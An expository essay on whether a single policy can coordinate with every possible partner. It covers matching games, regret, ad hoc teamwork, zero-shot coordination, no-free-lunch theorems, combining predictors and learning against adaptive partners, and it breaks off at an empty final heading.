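# Can one policy coordinate with every possible partner? No-free-lunch arguments and their limits

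## What it means to coordinate with every partner

In a coordination problem, two or more parties gain only if their choices fit together, and several combinations of choices would work about equally well. Economists and philosophers have long studied how people solve such problems. Researchers who build robots and software agents study them too, because a machine may have to work with a person, or with another maker's machine, that it has never met. Can one policy coordinate well with every partner, or does success always depend on who the partner is?

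Two people walk towards each other on a narrow path. They pass if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide. This is the smallest case of a matching game, in which both players have the same N actions (here two) and each scores 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If a designer controls how one walker behaves but not the other, the first is the agent and the second is the partner.

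A policy is a rule that gives a player's next action, or the odds of each action, for every history of play. "Keep left" and "toss a coin" are both policies, and so is "keep left at the first meeting, and afterwards take the side that the other walker took last time". Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) use this deliberately broad definition for both players in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. A learning algorithm also turns a history into a next action, so it counts as a policy, and any claim about all policies applies to agents that learn.

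The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the most with that partner. If the partner always keeps left on a path, the best response is to keep left too. Keeping left is also a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if both players follow it. People often rely on something outside the payoffs to settle on a convention. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give two classic examples in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*: the philosopher David Lewis's discussion of which side of the road to drive on, and the economist Thomas Schelling's question of where to look for a friend lost in New York. An agent without that shared background has only the payoffs to go on, and on the path these are the same for left and right. Treutlein and colleagues also describe robots that learn to avoid collisions by practising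 with copies of themselves. Each training run settles at random on swerving left or swerving right, so robots from separate runs crash into each other half the time.

### Which comes first, the partner or the policy

The agent's designer rarely knows which partner the agent will meet, but may know something about how likely each one is. A partner distribution is a set of possible partner policies and the probability of meeting each. For example, 80% of walkers in a town might always keep left and 20% always keep right.

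Two claims about such distributions sound alike:

- For every partner distribution, some policy does well.
- Some policy does well for every partner distribution.

The first is nearly trivial. Once the distribution is given, every policy has an expected score, and one can choose the policy with the highest score or, if there is no highest, one that comes as close as desired to the upper limit. In the town above, that policy is to keep left, which scores 0.8. If the share of left-keepers is q, the better side scores the larger of q and 1 − q, which is at least one half. Such a policy always exists, though finding it may take a great deal of computation in a complicated game.

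The second claim, the one at issue here, requires the designer to pick the policy before learning anything about the distribution. Keeping left scores 0.8 in the first town and 0.2 in a town with the proportions reversed. Having a good policy for each distribution does not imply that one policy is good for all of them.

The two claims are easy to confuse in practice. Agents are commonly trained to maximize their average score over a set of equally likely partners. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) point out in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* that the resulting policy's guarantee holds only for that distribution of partners. They also show that, for a finite set of partners, a policy's worst average score over all distributions equals its worst score with any single partner, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest score in it. Guaranteeing a minimum score under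 every distribution is therefore the same as guaranteeing it with each individual partner.

### Why the yardstick is regret

"Does well" still needs a definition, and it can't mean scoring high, because with some partners no policy does. Some partners toss a coin at every meeting, so every policy scores one half with them. Others might block the path whatever anyone does. If doing well meant scoring high, these partners would be enough to show that no policy can coordinate with every partner, for a reason unrelated to coordination. Villin and colleagues meet the same difficulty in training. An adversary that picks partners to lower the agent's score can pick the hopeless ones, from whom the agent learns nothing.

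The remedy is to compare the agent with what was achievable with that same partner. Regret is what the best response to a partner would have earned, minus what the agent's policy earns. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, call it cooperative regret and use it both to train agents and to find partners who give them trouble. Suppose that the agent on the path keeps left with probability 0.7 and meets each partner once:

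| Partner | Best response earns | Agent earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps left | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Always keeps right | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent has zero regret with the coin-tosser, because no other policy would have done better. Its regrets in the first two rows add up to 1 whatever odds it chooses, so they cannot both be zero.

A policy can be the best possible against a distribution of partners and still have high average regret against the partners in it. In a town split evenly between left-keepers and right-keepers, every policy scores one half on average in a single meeting, so every policy is the best possible. Someone who recognised each walker in advance would score 1, so the average regret of every policy is one half.

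The choice between score and regret affects what an agent learns. Villin and colleagues trained policies for three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. It is not a pure coordination game, but score and regret differ in the same way in such games. The training partners followed nine simple rules. One of them always defects, and nobody can earn more than 3 points against it in three rounds. A policy trained to make its worst score as high as possible mostly defected and secured those 3 points, but its largest regret was 9.00. A policy trained to keep its largest regret low had a worst score of 2.26 and a largest regret of 3.79. Villin and colleagues think the raw score is the better target where the result must never fall below some floor, as with casualties in surgery. For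 the question of whether one policy suits every partner, regret seems the right measure, although zero regret with a hopeless partner is still a poor result.

### One meeting or many, fixed partners or adaptive ones

A single round of the matching game has no history, so a policy is just the probability of each action. If the same two walkers meet every morning, the agent can use what it has seen. Suppose it takes whichever side the partner took last time. It then collides at most once with a partner who always keeps left or always keeps right. Over 100 mornings it earns at least 99 points, compared with 100 for the best response, and its regret per meeting shrinks towards zero as the number of meetings grows. Failing to coordinate in a single round therefore doesn't rule out coordinating in repeated play.

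The policy worked because the partner was fixed, meaning its odds of going left did not depend on the agent's actions. Copying the last move would be a mistake against a fixed partner who goes left 60% of the time, but the agent could count the partner's moves and settle on the more frequent side. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) describe this as the simplest case, in which the agent should learn what its partner does and play the best response. They add that even a simple repeated game can become intricate once the partner may adapt as well.

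An adaptive partner is one whose actions depend on what the agent has done, whether or not the partner's rule for choosing them changes. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) mentions flocking, where each teammate follows a fixed rule but moves in response to the agent. Working out what another policy would have earned with such a partner requires accounting for how the partner would have responded to it. Suppose a partner takes the side each morning that the agent took the morning before, and the agent alternates between left and right. After the first morning they collide every time. If the agent had always kept left, the partner would have copied it, and they would have passed safely every morning from the second on. But the partner actually went left on half the mornings, so the agent may wrongly conclude that always keeping left would have earned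 about one half per meeting.

Loftin and Oliehoek call the two calculations external regret and adaptive regret. External regret keeps the partner's recorded actions fixed and changes only the agent's, which gives one half in this example. Adaptive regret lets the partner respond to the other policy from the start, which gives 1. Only adaptive regret fits the definition of regret used here, because a best response is a response to the partner's policy, not to its past moves. But it is much harder to estimate, since the agent sees only the history that its own actions helped to produce, and some adaptive partners respond to an early mismatch in ways that no later play can undo.

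### Two research problems and the partners they admit

Two lines of research have turned the question into a task for engineers, and they differ in whom they let the agent meet.

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of designing an agent to work with teammates it has not met and does not control. Stone and colleagues posed it as a challenge to the field in 2010, giving examples such as rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake site from different parts of the world. They proposed a test for comparing two candidate agents. The tester draws a task and a team from a pool of teammates, making sure the team is good enough at the task, then replaces a random member with each candidate in turn. The candidate with the higher total score over many draws is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool.

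The pool of partners can be very wide and may include old programs that nobody can alter now. Its members need not know that they are part of a team, but they must be competent. Stone and colleagues count a partner as competent if it belongs to at least one team in the pool that reaches a minimum expected score. Mirsky and colleagues add that teammates share the common objective, though they may also have aims of their own that do not conflict with it. Wang and colleagues define competence by the best response, so a partner qualifies if some policy would reach a set score with it. On the path, a threshold above one half excludes the coin-tosser. The walker who always keeps left and the one who always keeps right both remain, because each is a good partner for somebody. The competence condition therefore does not resolve the conflict between conventions.

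Stone and colleagues write that a successful agent must perform well with any set of teammates, which is the second of the two claims above. But their test adds up scores over draws from a given pool, which is closer to the first claim. Treutlein and colleagues also read the problem in a way closer to the first claim, as learning a best response to a distribution over team members.

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with an independently trained partner without practice together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduced it by asking which learning rule designers should agree on if they must separately build agents that will later have to interact. Their example is self-driving cars from different firms. The designers can agree on the rule but not on the policies it produces, and the agents then play a single game, which may last many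 moves, with no time for further training. This setting includes far fewer partners than ad hoc teamwork does, because the agent has to coordinate only with partners that somebody has also prepared for it.

In Hu and colleagues' lever game, the best choice depends on which partners are admitted. Two players each pull one of ten levers and earn something only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Two designers who cannot agree on names for the levers have no way to single out one of the nine, and if each agent picks among them at random, the expected payoff is about 0.11. Both designers can single out the tenth, so the sensible rule is to pull it and earn 0.9. Hu and colleagues' learning rule, other-play, makes this choice. Suppose instead that the agent meets partners who have each practised with a copy of themselves and settled on one of the nine. Treutlein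 and colleagues observe that the best reply to this population is to choose at random among the nine, since the tenth lever would earn nothing.

Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players always receive identical rewards. The games in use do have identical rewards, but this description leaves out the restriction on partners that matters most in the lever game. Treutlein and colleagues propose a stricter version of that restriction than Hu and colleagues did, in which the designers may share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but no code, parameters or random seeds.

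Researchers measure success by comparing a policy's score with the partner it trained with (self-play) to its score with partners from separate training runs (cross-play). A large gap means the policies rely on arbitrary conventions. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that the separate runs nearly always come from one program started with different random seeds, which is a narrower set of partners than the problem statement allows. They tested the other-play method in the cooperative game Yokai with 11 variants of the program, and found an average cross-play score of 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants. Testing only with different seeds therefore seems safe for other-play in Yokai, though one team made all the variants.

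The simplest negative answer is that for every policy that does not learn, there is some partner with whom another policy would have earned more. Loftin and Oliehoek extend this answer to learning, arguing that for every learning algorithm there is an adaptive partner with whom it earns less in the long run than the best of a few constant policies. A more hopeful answer is possible if partners are helpful, because an agent that can recognise success can then keep trying until it succeeds. Loftin and Oliehoek themselves suggest assuming that partners are rational and adapt only in ways that serve the shared goal. Hu and colleagues assume instead that partners come from the same kind of training as the agent. Wang and colleagues and Villin and colleagues train the agent with many kinds of partner and aim to keep its worst regret small, since zero regret may be unattainable.

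## Why no fixed policy suits every partner

### The worst case in a single meeting

In one round of the matching game, a policy is a list of N probabilities, one for each action, that add up to 1. At least one of them must be 1/N or less, because N numbers larger than 1/N would add up to more than 1. If the partner always plays the agent's least likely action, the agent therefore earns at most 1/N on average. The best response to this partner is to always play that action too, which earns 1. The agent's regret is therefore at least 1 − 1/N, which is one half on the path with two sides and 0.9 with ten actions.

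A policy that picks each of the N actions with probability 1/N never does worse than this limit, because it earns 1/N on average with every partner. If a partner always plays the same action, an agent's average score with that partner equals the probability that the agent plays that action. The agent's scores with the N partners of this kind, one for each action, therefore add up to 1. If the agent favours one action, its score with one of these partners rises and its total score with the others falls by the same amount. With ten actions, an agent that earns 0.55 with one of these partners earns a total of 0.45 with the other nine.

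The proof shows only that each policy does badly with some partner. That partner need not be hostile or know the agent's policy. An agent that keeps left 70% of the time does worst with an ordinary right-keeper, who passes every other right-keeper safely. No single partner defeats every policy, since an agent that keeps right has no trouble with the right-keeper. A designer could prepare N policies, one for each action. These would form a simple coverage set (a set of policies that contains a best response to every partner considered), but in a single round the agent cannot tell which one to use.

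### From single partners to mixtures

The claim under examination concerns every partner distribution, and there are infinitely many of those even on the path. A minimum score guaranteed with every single partner also holds for every mixture, and the same is true of a limit on regret, even though the best response changes with the mixture. Write μ(j) for the probability of meeting partner j, and u(π, j) for what policy π earns with that partner. The regret of π with the whole distribution compares it with the one policy that suits the mixture best:

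R(π, μ) = max over π′ of Σ μ(j) u(π′, j) − Σ μ(j) u(π, j)

The maximum here requires a single policy π′ for all the partners. Someone who could pick a separate best response for each partner would earn at least as much, so

R(π, μ) ≤ Σ μ(j) R(π, j)

where R(π, j) is the regret with partner j alone. The right-hand side is an average, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. So the regret with a mixture is never higher than the regret with the worst partner in it. The same reasoning applies to a blend of two distributions: regret with the blend is at most the same blend of the two regrets. Functions with this property are called convex, and a convex function of the distribution is largest at a corner, where all the probability falls on one partner. A policy that keeps its regret below some level with every single partner therefore keeps it below that level with every distribution.

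For the agent that keeps left with probability 0.7, the figures run as follows:

| Share of left-keepers | Best single policy earns | Agent earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The inequality holds in only one direction. In the evenly split town, this agent has zero regret overall but a regret of 0.7 with each right-keeper. A policy can therefore show no regret in a trial with a mixed group of partners and still do badly with some of them.

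### The average over every possible partner

The average-case argument addresses the possibility that such bad partners are rare, and that some policy might do well with most partners even though none does well with all. It also covers repeated play, where the agent can learn.

A deterministic partner works like a lookup table that lists its next action for every possible history. With two actions, left and right, and two rounds, there are five histories: the empty one before the first round, and the four possible outcomes of that round. Each entry is left or right, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible partners. With three rounds, there are 21 histories and 2²¹ = 2,097,152 possible partners.

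Suppose the designer draws one of these tables uniformly at random. This is the same as filling in each entry independently with a roll of a fair N-sided die. The partner uses a new entry each round, because the history grows by one meeting each time, and the entries already used give no information about the next one. The partner's next action is therefore equally likely to be any of the N, and the agent matches it with probability 1/N whatever it does. Over T rounds, every policy has an expected score of T/N points.

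The two-round case is small enough to check by counting. Any agent that does not randomise matches twice with 8 of the 32 partners, once with 16 and never with the remaining 8, for an average of one point. The expected score of an agent that randomises is an average of such results, so it is also one point.

Learning does not change the average score, because the argument holds however the agent uses what it has seen. An agent that copies its partner's last move does almost perfectly with anyone who keeps to one side. But over 100 mornings with a partner who alternates between left and right, it collides every time after the first and earns at most 1 point. Its average across all deterministic partners is 50, the same as for an agent that always does the opposite of its partner's last move. Someone who knew a partner's table could predict every move, so the best response to each partner earns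 the full 100. The average regret is therefore T(1 − 1/N), which is 50 points here.

The tie between policies depends on the payoffs, however. Against a partner drawn in this way, an action's expected payoff is its plain average over everything the partner might do, so all policies tie only if that average is the same for every action. In the matching game it is always 1/N. Suppose that the agent on the path can also step aside and wait, which pays 0.6 whatever the partner does. Left and right still average 0.5, so waiting is now the best policy on average and earns 60 points over 100 mornings. The worst-case argument still holds in a weaker form. Waiting earns 0.4 less than the best response to either a left-keeper or a right-keeper, and no mixture of the three actions brings the larger of those two regrets below 0.4.

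The lever game breaks the tie in the opposite direction. Against a partner who picks randomly among the ten levers, each of the nine levers that pay 1 averages 0.1, and the lever that pays 0.9 averages 0.09. The 0.9 lever is the worst choice on this average, although it is the sensible one for two designers who have no names for the levers. Comparable theorems about machine learning have a similar limit. They hold when the score is a plain count of errors but need not hold for other measures, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) note in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*.

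### The theorem about search

The average-case argument has the same form as a well-known result about search. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers programs that look for the point with the lowest value in a large but finite set. Such a program tries one point at a time and uses all the values observed so far to choose the next. Summed over every possible assignment of values to points, the probability of observing any particular sequence of values is the same for every program. Any measure of success that depends only on the observed values therefore has the same average for every program. A program that always moves to lower values does no better on this average than one that always moves to higher values or one that picks points at random. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Igel and Toussaint) gives the average number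 of trials needed to find one of n optimal points among M as (M + 1)/(n + 1). With 100 points and one optimum, every program needs 50.5 trials on average.

An objective function is again a table of values filled in at random, and the proof again works only if the program never reads the same entry twice. Wolpert and Macready ensure this by counting only distinct points, so a program gains nothing from visiting a point twice. Repeated play needs no such rule, because no two meetings have the same history.

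Two policies with the same average regret can have very different worst cases. Wolpert and Macready point out that one program may beat another by a lot on a few problems and lose to it by a little on many, so that they tie on average even though only the second ever loses badly. On the path, an agent that always keeps left has a regret of 0 with one kind of steadfast walker and 1 with the other, while an agent that tosses a coin has a regret of one half with each, so both average one half. A designer who worries about the worst partner should prefer the coin-tosser, and this is consistent with the average-case theorem.

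### Why the uniform average is disputed

Almost no partners drawn uniformly resemble anyone a designer would expect to meet. Over three rounds on the path, only 2 of the 2,097,152 tables have the same side in every entry. In a typical table, the actions for two histories that differ by a single move are unrelated. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) raises the corresponding objection about search, that a uniform distribution puts the vast majority of its weight on nearly random functions. The paper proposes drawing computer programs at random instead of functions, which gives more weight to functions with some structure.

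Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the difficulty with someone who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from the previous mornings alone, whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty, and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three, two mistakes on another three, and three mistakes on the last. Scores in the matching game with two actions and three rounds follow the same pattern. Every policy that does not randomise matches three times with one eighth of the partners, twice with three eighths, once with three eighths, and never with the remaining eighth. But treating the eight oatmeal sequences as equally likely assumes that past mornings are no guide to the next one, which is why all the rules do equally well on average.

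Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the uniform distribution is a tool for proofs and that nobody needs to believe in it. For him, the important result is that if a program beats random search on one set of problems, it must do correspondingly worse on all the others, however likely the problems are. Scientists usually choose between methods by testing them on held-out data and keeping the best one. Wolpert points out that keeping the worst one would do equally well averaged over all problems, so the usual procedure needs some assumption about the world to justify it. Similarly, in the path example, an agent that sticks with the side that has led to the most collisions does as well, averaged over all partners, as one that sticks with the side that has led to the fewest.

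The offsetting losses do no harm if they occur only with partners whom nobody meets. Wolpert has a further argument against this reply. If one averages over all the ways in which problems might be distributed, instead of over the problems themselves, all programs again perform equally well. A critic who says only that the real distribution is not uniform has therefore given no reason to favour a particular program. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer an earlier version of this argument by saying that the same doubt applies to distributions, because it is unclear why they should all count equally. They also object that Wolpert asks the user of a program to show that the world suits it, when they think he should first justify the uniform average, or indeed the assumption that problems come from any distribution at all.

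Critics of the theorem have made the same mistake in the other direction. Igel and Toussaint proved that all search programs perform equally well on average exactly when any two problems with the same costs in a different arrangement are equally likely. A randomly chosen distribution has zero probability of meeting this condition, they add, and they conclude that it will not hold in realistic cases. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) objects that real distributions are not picked at random from all possible distributions either. Igel and Toussaint also give a better argument, based on the fact that neighbouring points have fairly similar costs in most real problems. If the cost can never jump between neighbours by as much as the full range of costs, the condition fails and some programs do better than others on average.

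In the matching game, all policies tie if the partner's next action is uniformly random after every history that can arise. If the action is even slightly predictable after one of those histories, an agent that plays the most likely action there earns more than 1/N in that round. Real partners are surely predictable to some extent, so I would not put much weight on the tie as a description of them. But as Wolpert and Macready cautioned in 1997, the existence of structure does not justify a choice of program unless the designer knows what the structure is. For example, copying a walker's last move works well in a town where walkers keep to one side, while doing the opposite works well in a town where they alternate. A designer who knows only that the town is regular cannot choose between the two policies.

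Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that does not rely on an average. For every learning rule that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such rule does well. This rules out a universal learner and has the same form as the worst-case result about partners, but it does not imply that all learning rules are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Gordon Belot's work on predicting endless sequences. In that setting, every rule has an alternative that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so some rules are better than others but none is best.

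Their own solution is to judge a learning method by how well it does relative to a model, meaning an explicit assumption about which patterns are possible, instead of expecting data alone to justify the method. Many standard methods already take such a model as an input. In the matching game, the designer would similarly state what kind of partner to expect and ask for a policy that does well with that kind. Someone still has to defend that assumption, but it covers only particular partners rather than every possible table.

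### Champions and their worst opponents

In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready found that their search theorem fails for some problems with more than one player. In their setup, a designer runs a limited number of training games and uses the results to choose one policy, the champion, which then faces an opponent outside the designer's control. They call this self-play, a broader use of the term than scoring a policy with the partner it trained with. The champion's score is its payoff against the most damaging reply the opponent could make.

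Their smallest example has two candidate policies, A and B, and two possible replies to each. Every payoff is either 1/2 or 1, which makes 16 possible payoff tables. Suppose that the designer can look at only two of the four payoffs:

- One method looks at both replies to A. It chooses A if both payoffs are 1, and B otherwise.
- Another method looks at one reply to A and one reply to B. It chooses the policy with the higher payoff, and A if they are equal.

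In 7 of the 16 tables, at least one policy earns 1 against both replies. The method that examines A thoroughly finds such a policy in all 7, while the method that samples each policy once finds one in only 6. Averaged over all 16 tables, their champions score about 0.72 and 0.69 respectively. The thorough method is therefore better on a uniform average, without any other information favouring it.

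The 1997 theorem assumed that success depends only on the values the program has seen. A champion's score depends on the worst reply, which the designer may never have observed, so the choice of which payoffs to examine matters. Wolpert and Macready found the same advantage on average in larger games. Their introduction describes some algorithms as superior to others for all problems, but in their simulations of larger games the thorough method did at least as well as the alternative in only about 60% to 75% of cases.

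The result T/N for repeated play is unaffected, because the agent there scores only what it earns in play. The 2005 result applies instead when a designer trains a policy with some partners and then judges it by the worst partner it might meet. Some ways of choosing training partners can then be better than others, even without any knowledge of the game. But no training method can produce a policy that suits every partner, because in 9 of the 16 tables each policy has a reply that holds it to 1/2.

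### Combining the judgements of two competent predictors

All the arguments so far concern players who must choose matching actions. A person and a machine that assess the same case must also combine their judgments, and a fixed policy for doing so can fail even when no partner is erratic. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers two or more predictors who each give the probability that the answer to a question is yes, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Each predictor is calibrated, so when it gives a probability of 0.6, the answer is yes 60% of the time. A combining rule, fixed in advance, turns the predictions into a single yes or no. It uses only the predictions and makes no random choices. Its score is the share of cases it gets right.

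Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate predictor it draws on, whatever the cases are like. This is a low standard, but their theorem states that a reliable rule must always follow the same predictor, except when another predictor is certain, giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (If the chosen predictor gives exactly one half, the rule may answer either way, as long as it always answers the same way.) Averaging the predictions, taking a majority vote and trusting the most confident predictor are all unreliable, because each can be less accurate than every predictor it draws on.

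The following 64 cases, built using the method in their proof, show how this happens to a rule that averages two predictions and rounds the result. The true answer is coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Predictions | Truth | Cases | Errors by predictor 1 | Errors by predictor 2 | Errors by rounded average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 and 0.1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
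| 0.6 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 and 0 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 64 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Both predictors are calibrated. Predictor 1 outputs 0.6 in five cases, where the answer is yes in three, and 0.1 in thirty cases, where the answer is also yes in three. Whenever it outputs 0, the answer is no. The same holds for predictor 2 with the rows exchanged. Each predictor alone makes 5 errors. The average of their outputs is below one half in every row, so the combining rule always outputs no and misses all 6 yes cases. Trusting the more confident predictor leads to the same 6 errors.

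The table also shows how the general proof works. A rule that does not always follow predictor 1 must disagree with it on some pair of predictions, here 0.6 and 0.1. Peng and colleagues make the rule wrong on that pair, then add enough other cases of the right kinds to keep both predictors calibrated. In the resulting upper half of the table, predictor 1 makes 2 errors, while predictor 2 and the rule make 3 each. The lower half does the same with the predictors' roles exchanged. Both predictors are calibrated in each half, so they remain calibrated when the halves are combined. The errors add up, and the rule makes more in total than either predictor. With more than two predictors, the proof builds one such set of cases for each predictor and combines the sets in equal shares.

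The exception for certainty allows limited cooperation. A rule that follows predictor 1 unless predictor 2 is certain makes only 3 errors in the 64 cases, because predictor 2 correctly overrides the two false alarms. A prediction of 0.95 would not be safe to follow in the same way, because it is right 95% of the time overall but may be right much less often when the other predictor disagrees.

Like the worst case in the matching game, this theorem shows how badly a rule can do on some set of cases. It does not depend on a uniform average or establish how common such cases are. It applies only to yes-or-no answers scored by the number of errors. Peng and colleagues note that averaging predictions is reliable when the score is the squared distance between prediction and truth, because the average then cannot do worse than the worst predictor.

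Researchers compared human-program teams with older methods of combining judgements that come with guarantees, and found two conditions that explain the difference. One is independence. In Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, each juror is right with the same probability, above one half, and the jurors' mistakes are unrelated. Three such jurors who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 64.8% of the time. But nobody can guarantee that a person and a program will make unrelated mistakes.

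The other condition is knowing how the predictions relate to the truth, which some methods learn from past cases. In the 64 cases above, a record of earlier results would show that the answer is always yes when one predictor gives 0.6 and the other gives 0.1, and no otherwise. A rule based on that record makes no errors. But the record has to come from cases in which both predictors made a prediction and somebody later learned the truth, and two parties who have never worked together have no such cases.

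## Why learning during play does not remove the limit

In the repeated matching game, an agent that copies its partner's last move loses at most one round with a partner who always plays the same action, because nothing the agent does affects that partner. With an adaptive partner, trying an action can change how the partner plays later, because the partner responds to the history of play. Loftin and Oliehoek show that no agent can guarantee that it will learn to cooperate with every partner who never forgives a mistake. Less obviously, the same is true for partners who forgive every mistake.

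### Mistakes that nothing can repair

A grim-trigger policy cooperates until the other player breaks some rule and then punishes forever. Loftin and Oliehoek's first example uses two such partners, one that requires the agent to play action A and one that requires action B. An agent that always does what its partner requires earns 2 per round. After a single wrong action, it can earn at most 1 per round, whatever it does later.

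The agent has to act in the first round, before it can tell which partner it has. If it plays A with probability p, it earns 1 + p per round in the long run with the partner who requires A, and 2 − p with the one who requires B. The smaller of these is highest when p is one half, so the agent can guarantee at most 1.5 per round, whereas it could earn 2 if it knew its partner in advance. After one round the agent may know exactly which partner it has, but if it guessed wrong, that knowledge can't raise its long-run payoff above 1 per round.

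*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an even shorter proof of the same kind. The adversary picks an action that the agent plays in the first round with positive probability p. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the agent began with that action and 0 otherwise. The agent then loses p per round on average, while always playing a different action would have led to no loss. *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, by De Farias and Megiddo, had earlier described an opponent that a player can beat only if their opening moves happen to match a secret string.

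These examples show that some condition on the partner is necessary. They reveal little about cooperation, because few people would blame a learning algorithm for failing with a partner who never gives a second chance.

### Measuring regret when the partner responds

Let V(π) be the agent's average payoff per round over an infinitely long game if it follows policy π from the start and the partner responds to π. Loftin and Oliehoek compare a learning agent with the N policies that each play one action forever:

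adaptive regret = max over actions a of V(always a) − V(π)

The best constant action is a low standard because it never earns more than the best response to the partner. An agent with high adaptive regret on this measure therefore has at least as much regret against the best response.

External regret ignores the partner's responses, so it can be high even when a player could have gained little by playing differently. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 0.6, mutual defection pays each 0.2, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. They cooperate throughout and earn 0.6 per round. Against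 the recorded moves, constant defection would have earned 1 per round, so each player's external regret is 0.4 per round. But tit-for-tat would have answered a constant defector with defection from the second round on, leaving the defector with about 0.2 per round. Accounting for this response, the most either player could have gained over the whole game is 0.4, by defecting only in the last round.

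An algorithm that keeps external regret low in this game must end up defecting, and two such algorithms earn 0.2 each. Arora and colleagues add that a learner could even reduce its external regret without earning any more. If it finds an action that always causes a loss of 1 in the next round, whatever anyone then does, it can keep playing that action. It then loses 1 in every later round, but its external regret is low because every alternative would have lost just as much in those rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves a general conflict between external regret and policy regret, which counts the adversary's responses. Against some adversaries, a player who keeps either kind of regret low over time must have high regret of the other kind.

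An agent may not be able to achieve low external regret. *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* finds that the usual guarantees fail if one player is even slightly responsive. Adaptive regret is the better measure, but the agent still has to estimate it from a single history of play.

### Longer trials for partners who soon forget

De Farias and Megiddo's answer is to follow each candidate policy for long enough to see how the partner responds to it. Their strategic experts algorithm chooses among a finite set of policies, which they call experts. In the matching game the experts could be "always play action 1", "always play action 2" and so on. The algorithm works in phases:

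1. In phase i, pick an expert at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise pick the one with the highest average payoff so far.
2. Follow that expert for n rounds, where n is the number of times it has now been picked.
3. Update the expert's average with the payoffs actually earned in those rounds.

An expert's trials therefore grow longer each time it is picked, and its average includes only what it earned during those trials. Random picks become rarer but never stop, so the algorithm keeps testing every expert.

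The walker discussed earlier takes the side that the agent took the morning before. In a phase of 20 mornings on the left, only the first can go wrong, so the phase averages at least 19/20. Longer phases bring the measured average closer to 1, the average from keeping left forever.

The same thing happens with tit-for-tat in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. A phase of n defections earns at most 1 + 0.2(n − 1), because only the first defection can meet a cooperating partner. A phase of n cooperations earns at least 0.6(n − 1). With two-round phases, defection may look better, because it can earn up to 0.6 per round while cooperation can earn as little as 0.3. With phases of four or more rounds, cooperation looks better even in its worst case. At four rounds, it earns at least 0.45 per round, while defection earns at most 0.4. The algorithm then learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat,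 whereas an algorithm that scores each round separately learns to defect.

De Farias and Megiddo prove two guarantees. The first, which holds for any partner, is that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as any expert earned during the rounds in which the agent followed it. This holds even with a grim-trigger partner, because every expert earns little after the agent's first mistake. The second guarantee is more useful, but it requires a flexible partner. With such a partner, the agent earns as much as the best expert would have earned if the agent had followed it from the start.

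A partner is flexible with respect to an expert if the expert's average payoff approaches a long-run value μ at a guaranteed rate, whatever has happened before. Formally, there must be constants c and τ, with τ greater than 1/4, such that after every history the expert's average payoff over the next s rounds differs from the same μ by at most c/s^τ in expectation. The walker who copies the agent's last side qualifies with c = 1 and τ = 1, since at most one morning in s goes wrong. De Farias and Megiddo give further examples, such as partners who give recent events much more weight than old ones. They later generalised the method and refined the definition of an expert's learnable value in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (Farias and Megiddo, 2004).

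Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, extended the method to an infinite list of experts and improved its speed. They proved that the error shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/10) after t rounds, and they say this rate can be improved to nearly t^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 would take ten billion rounds at the slower rate and about a thousand at the faster one.

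### A common learning rule that is not flexible

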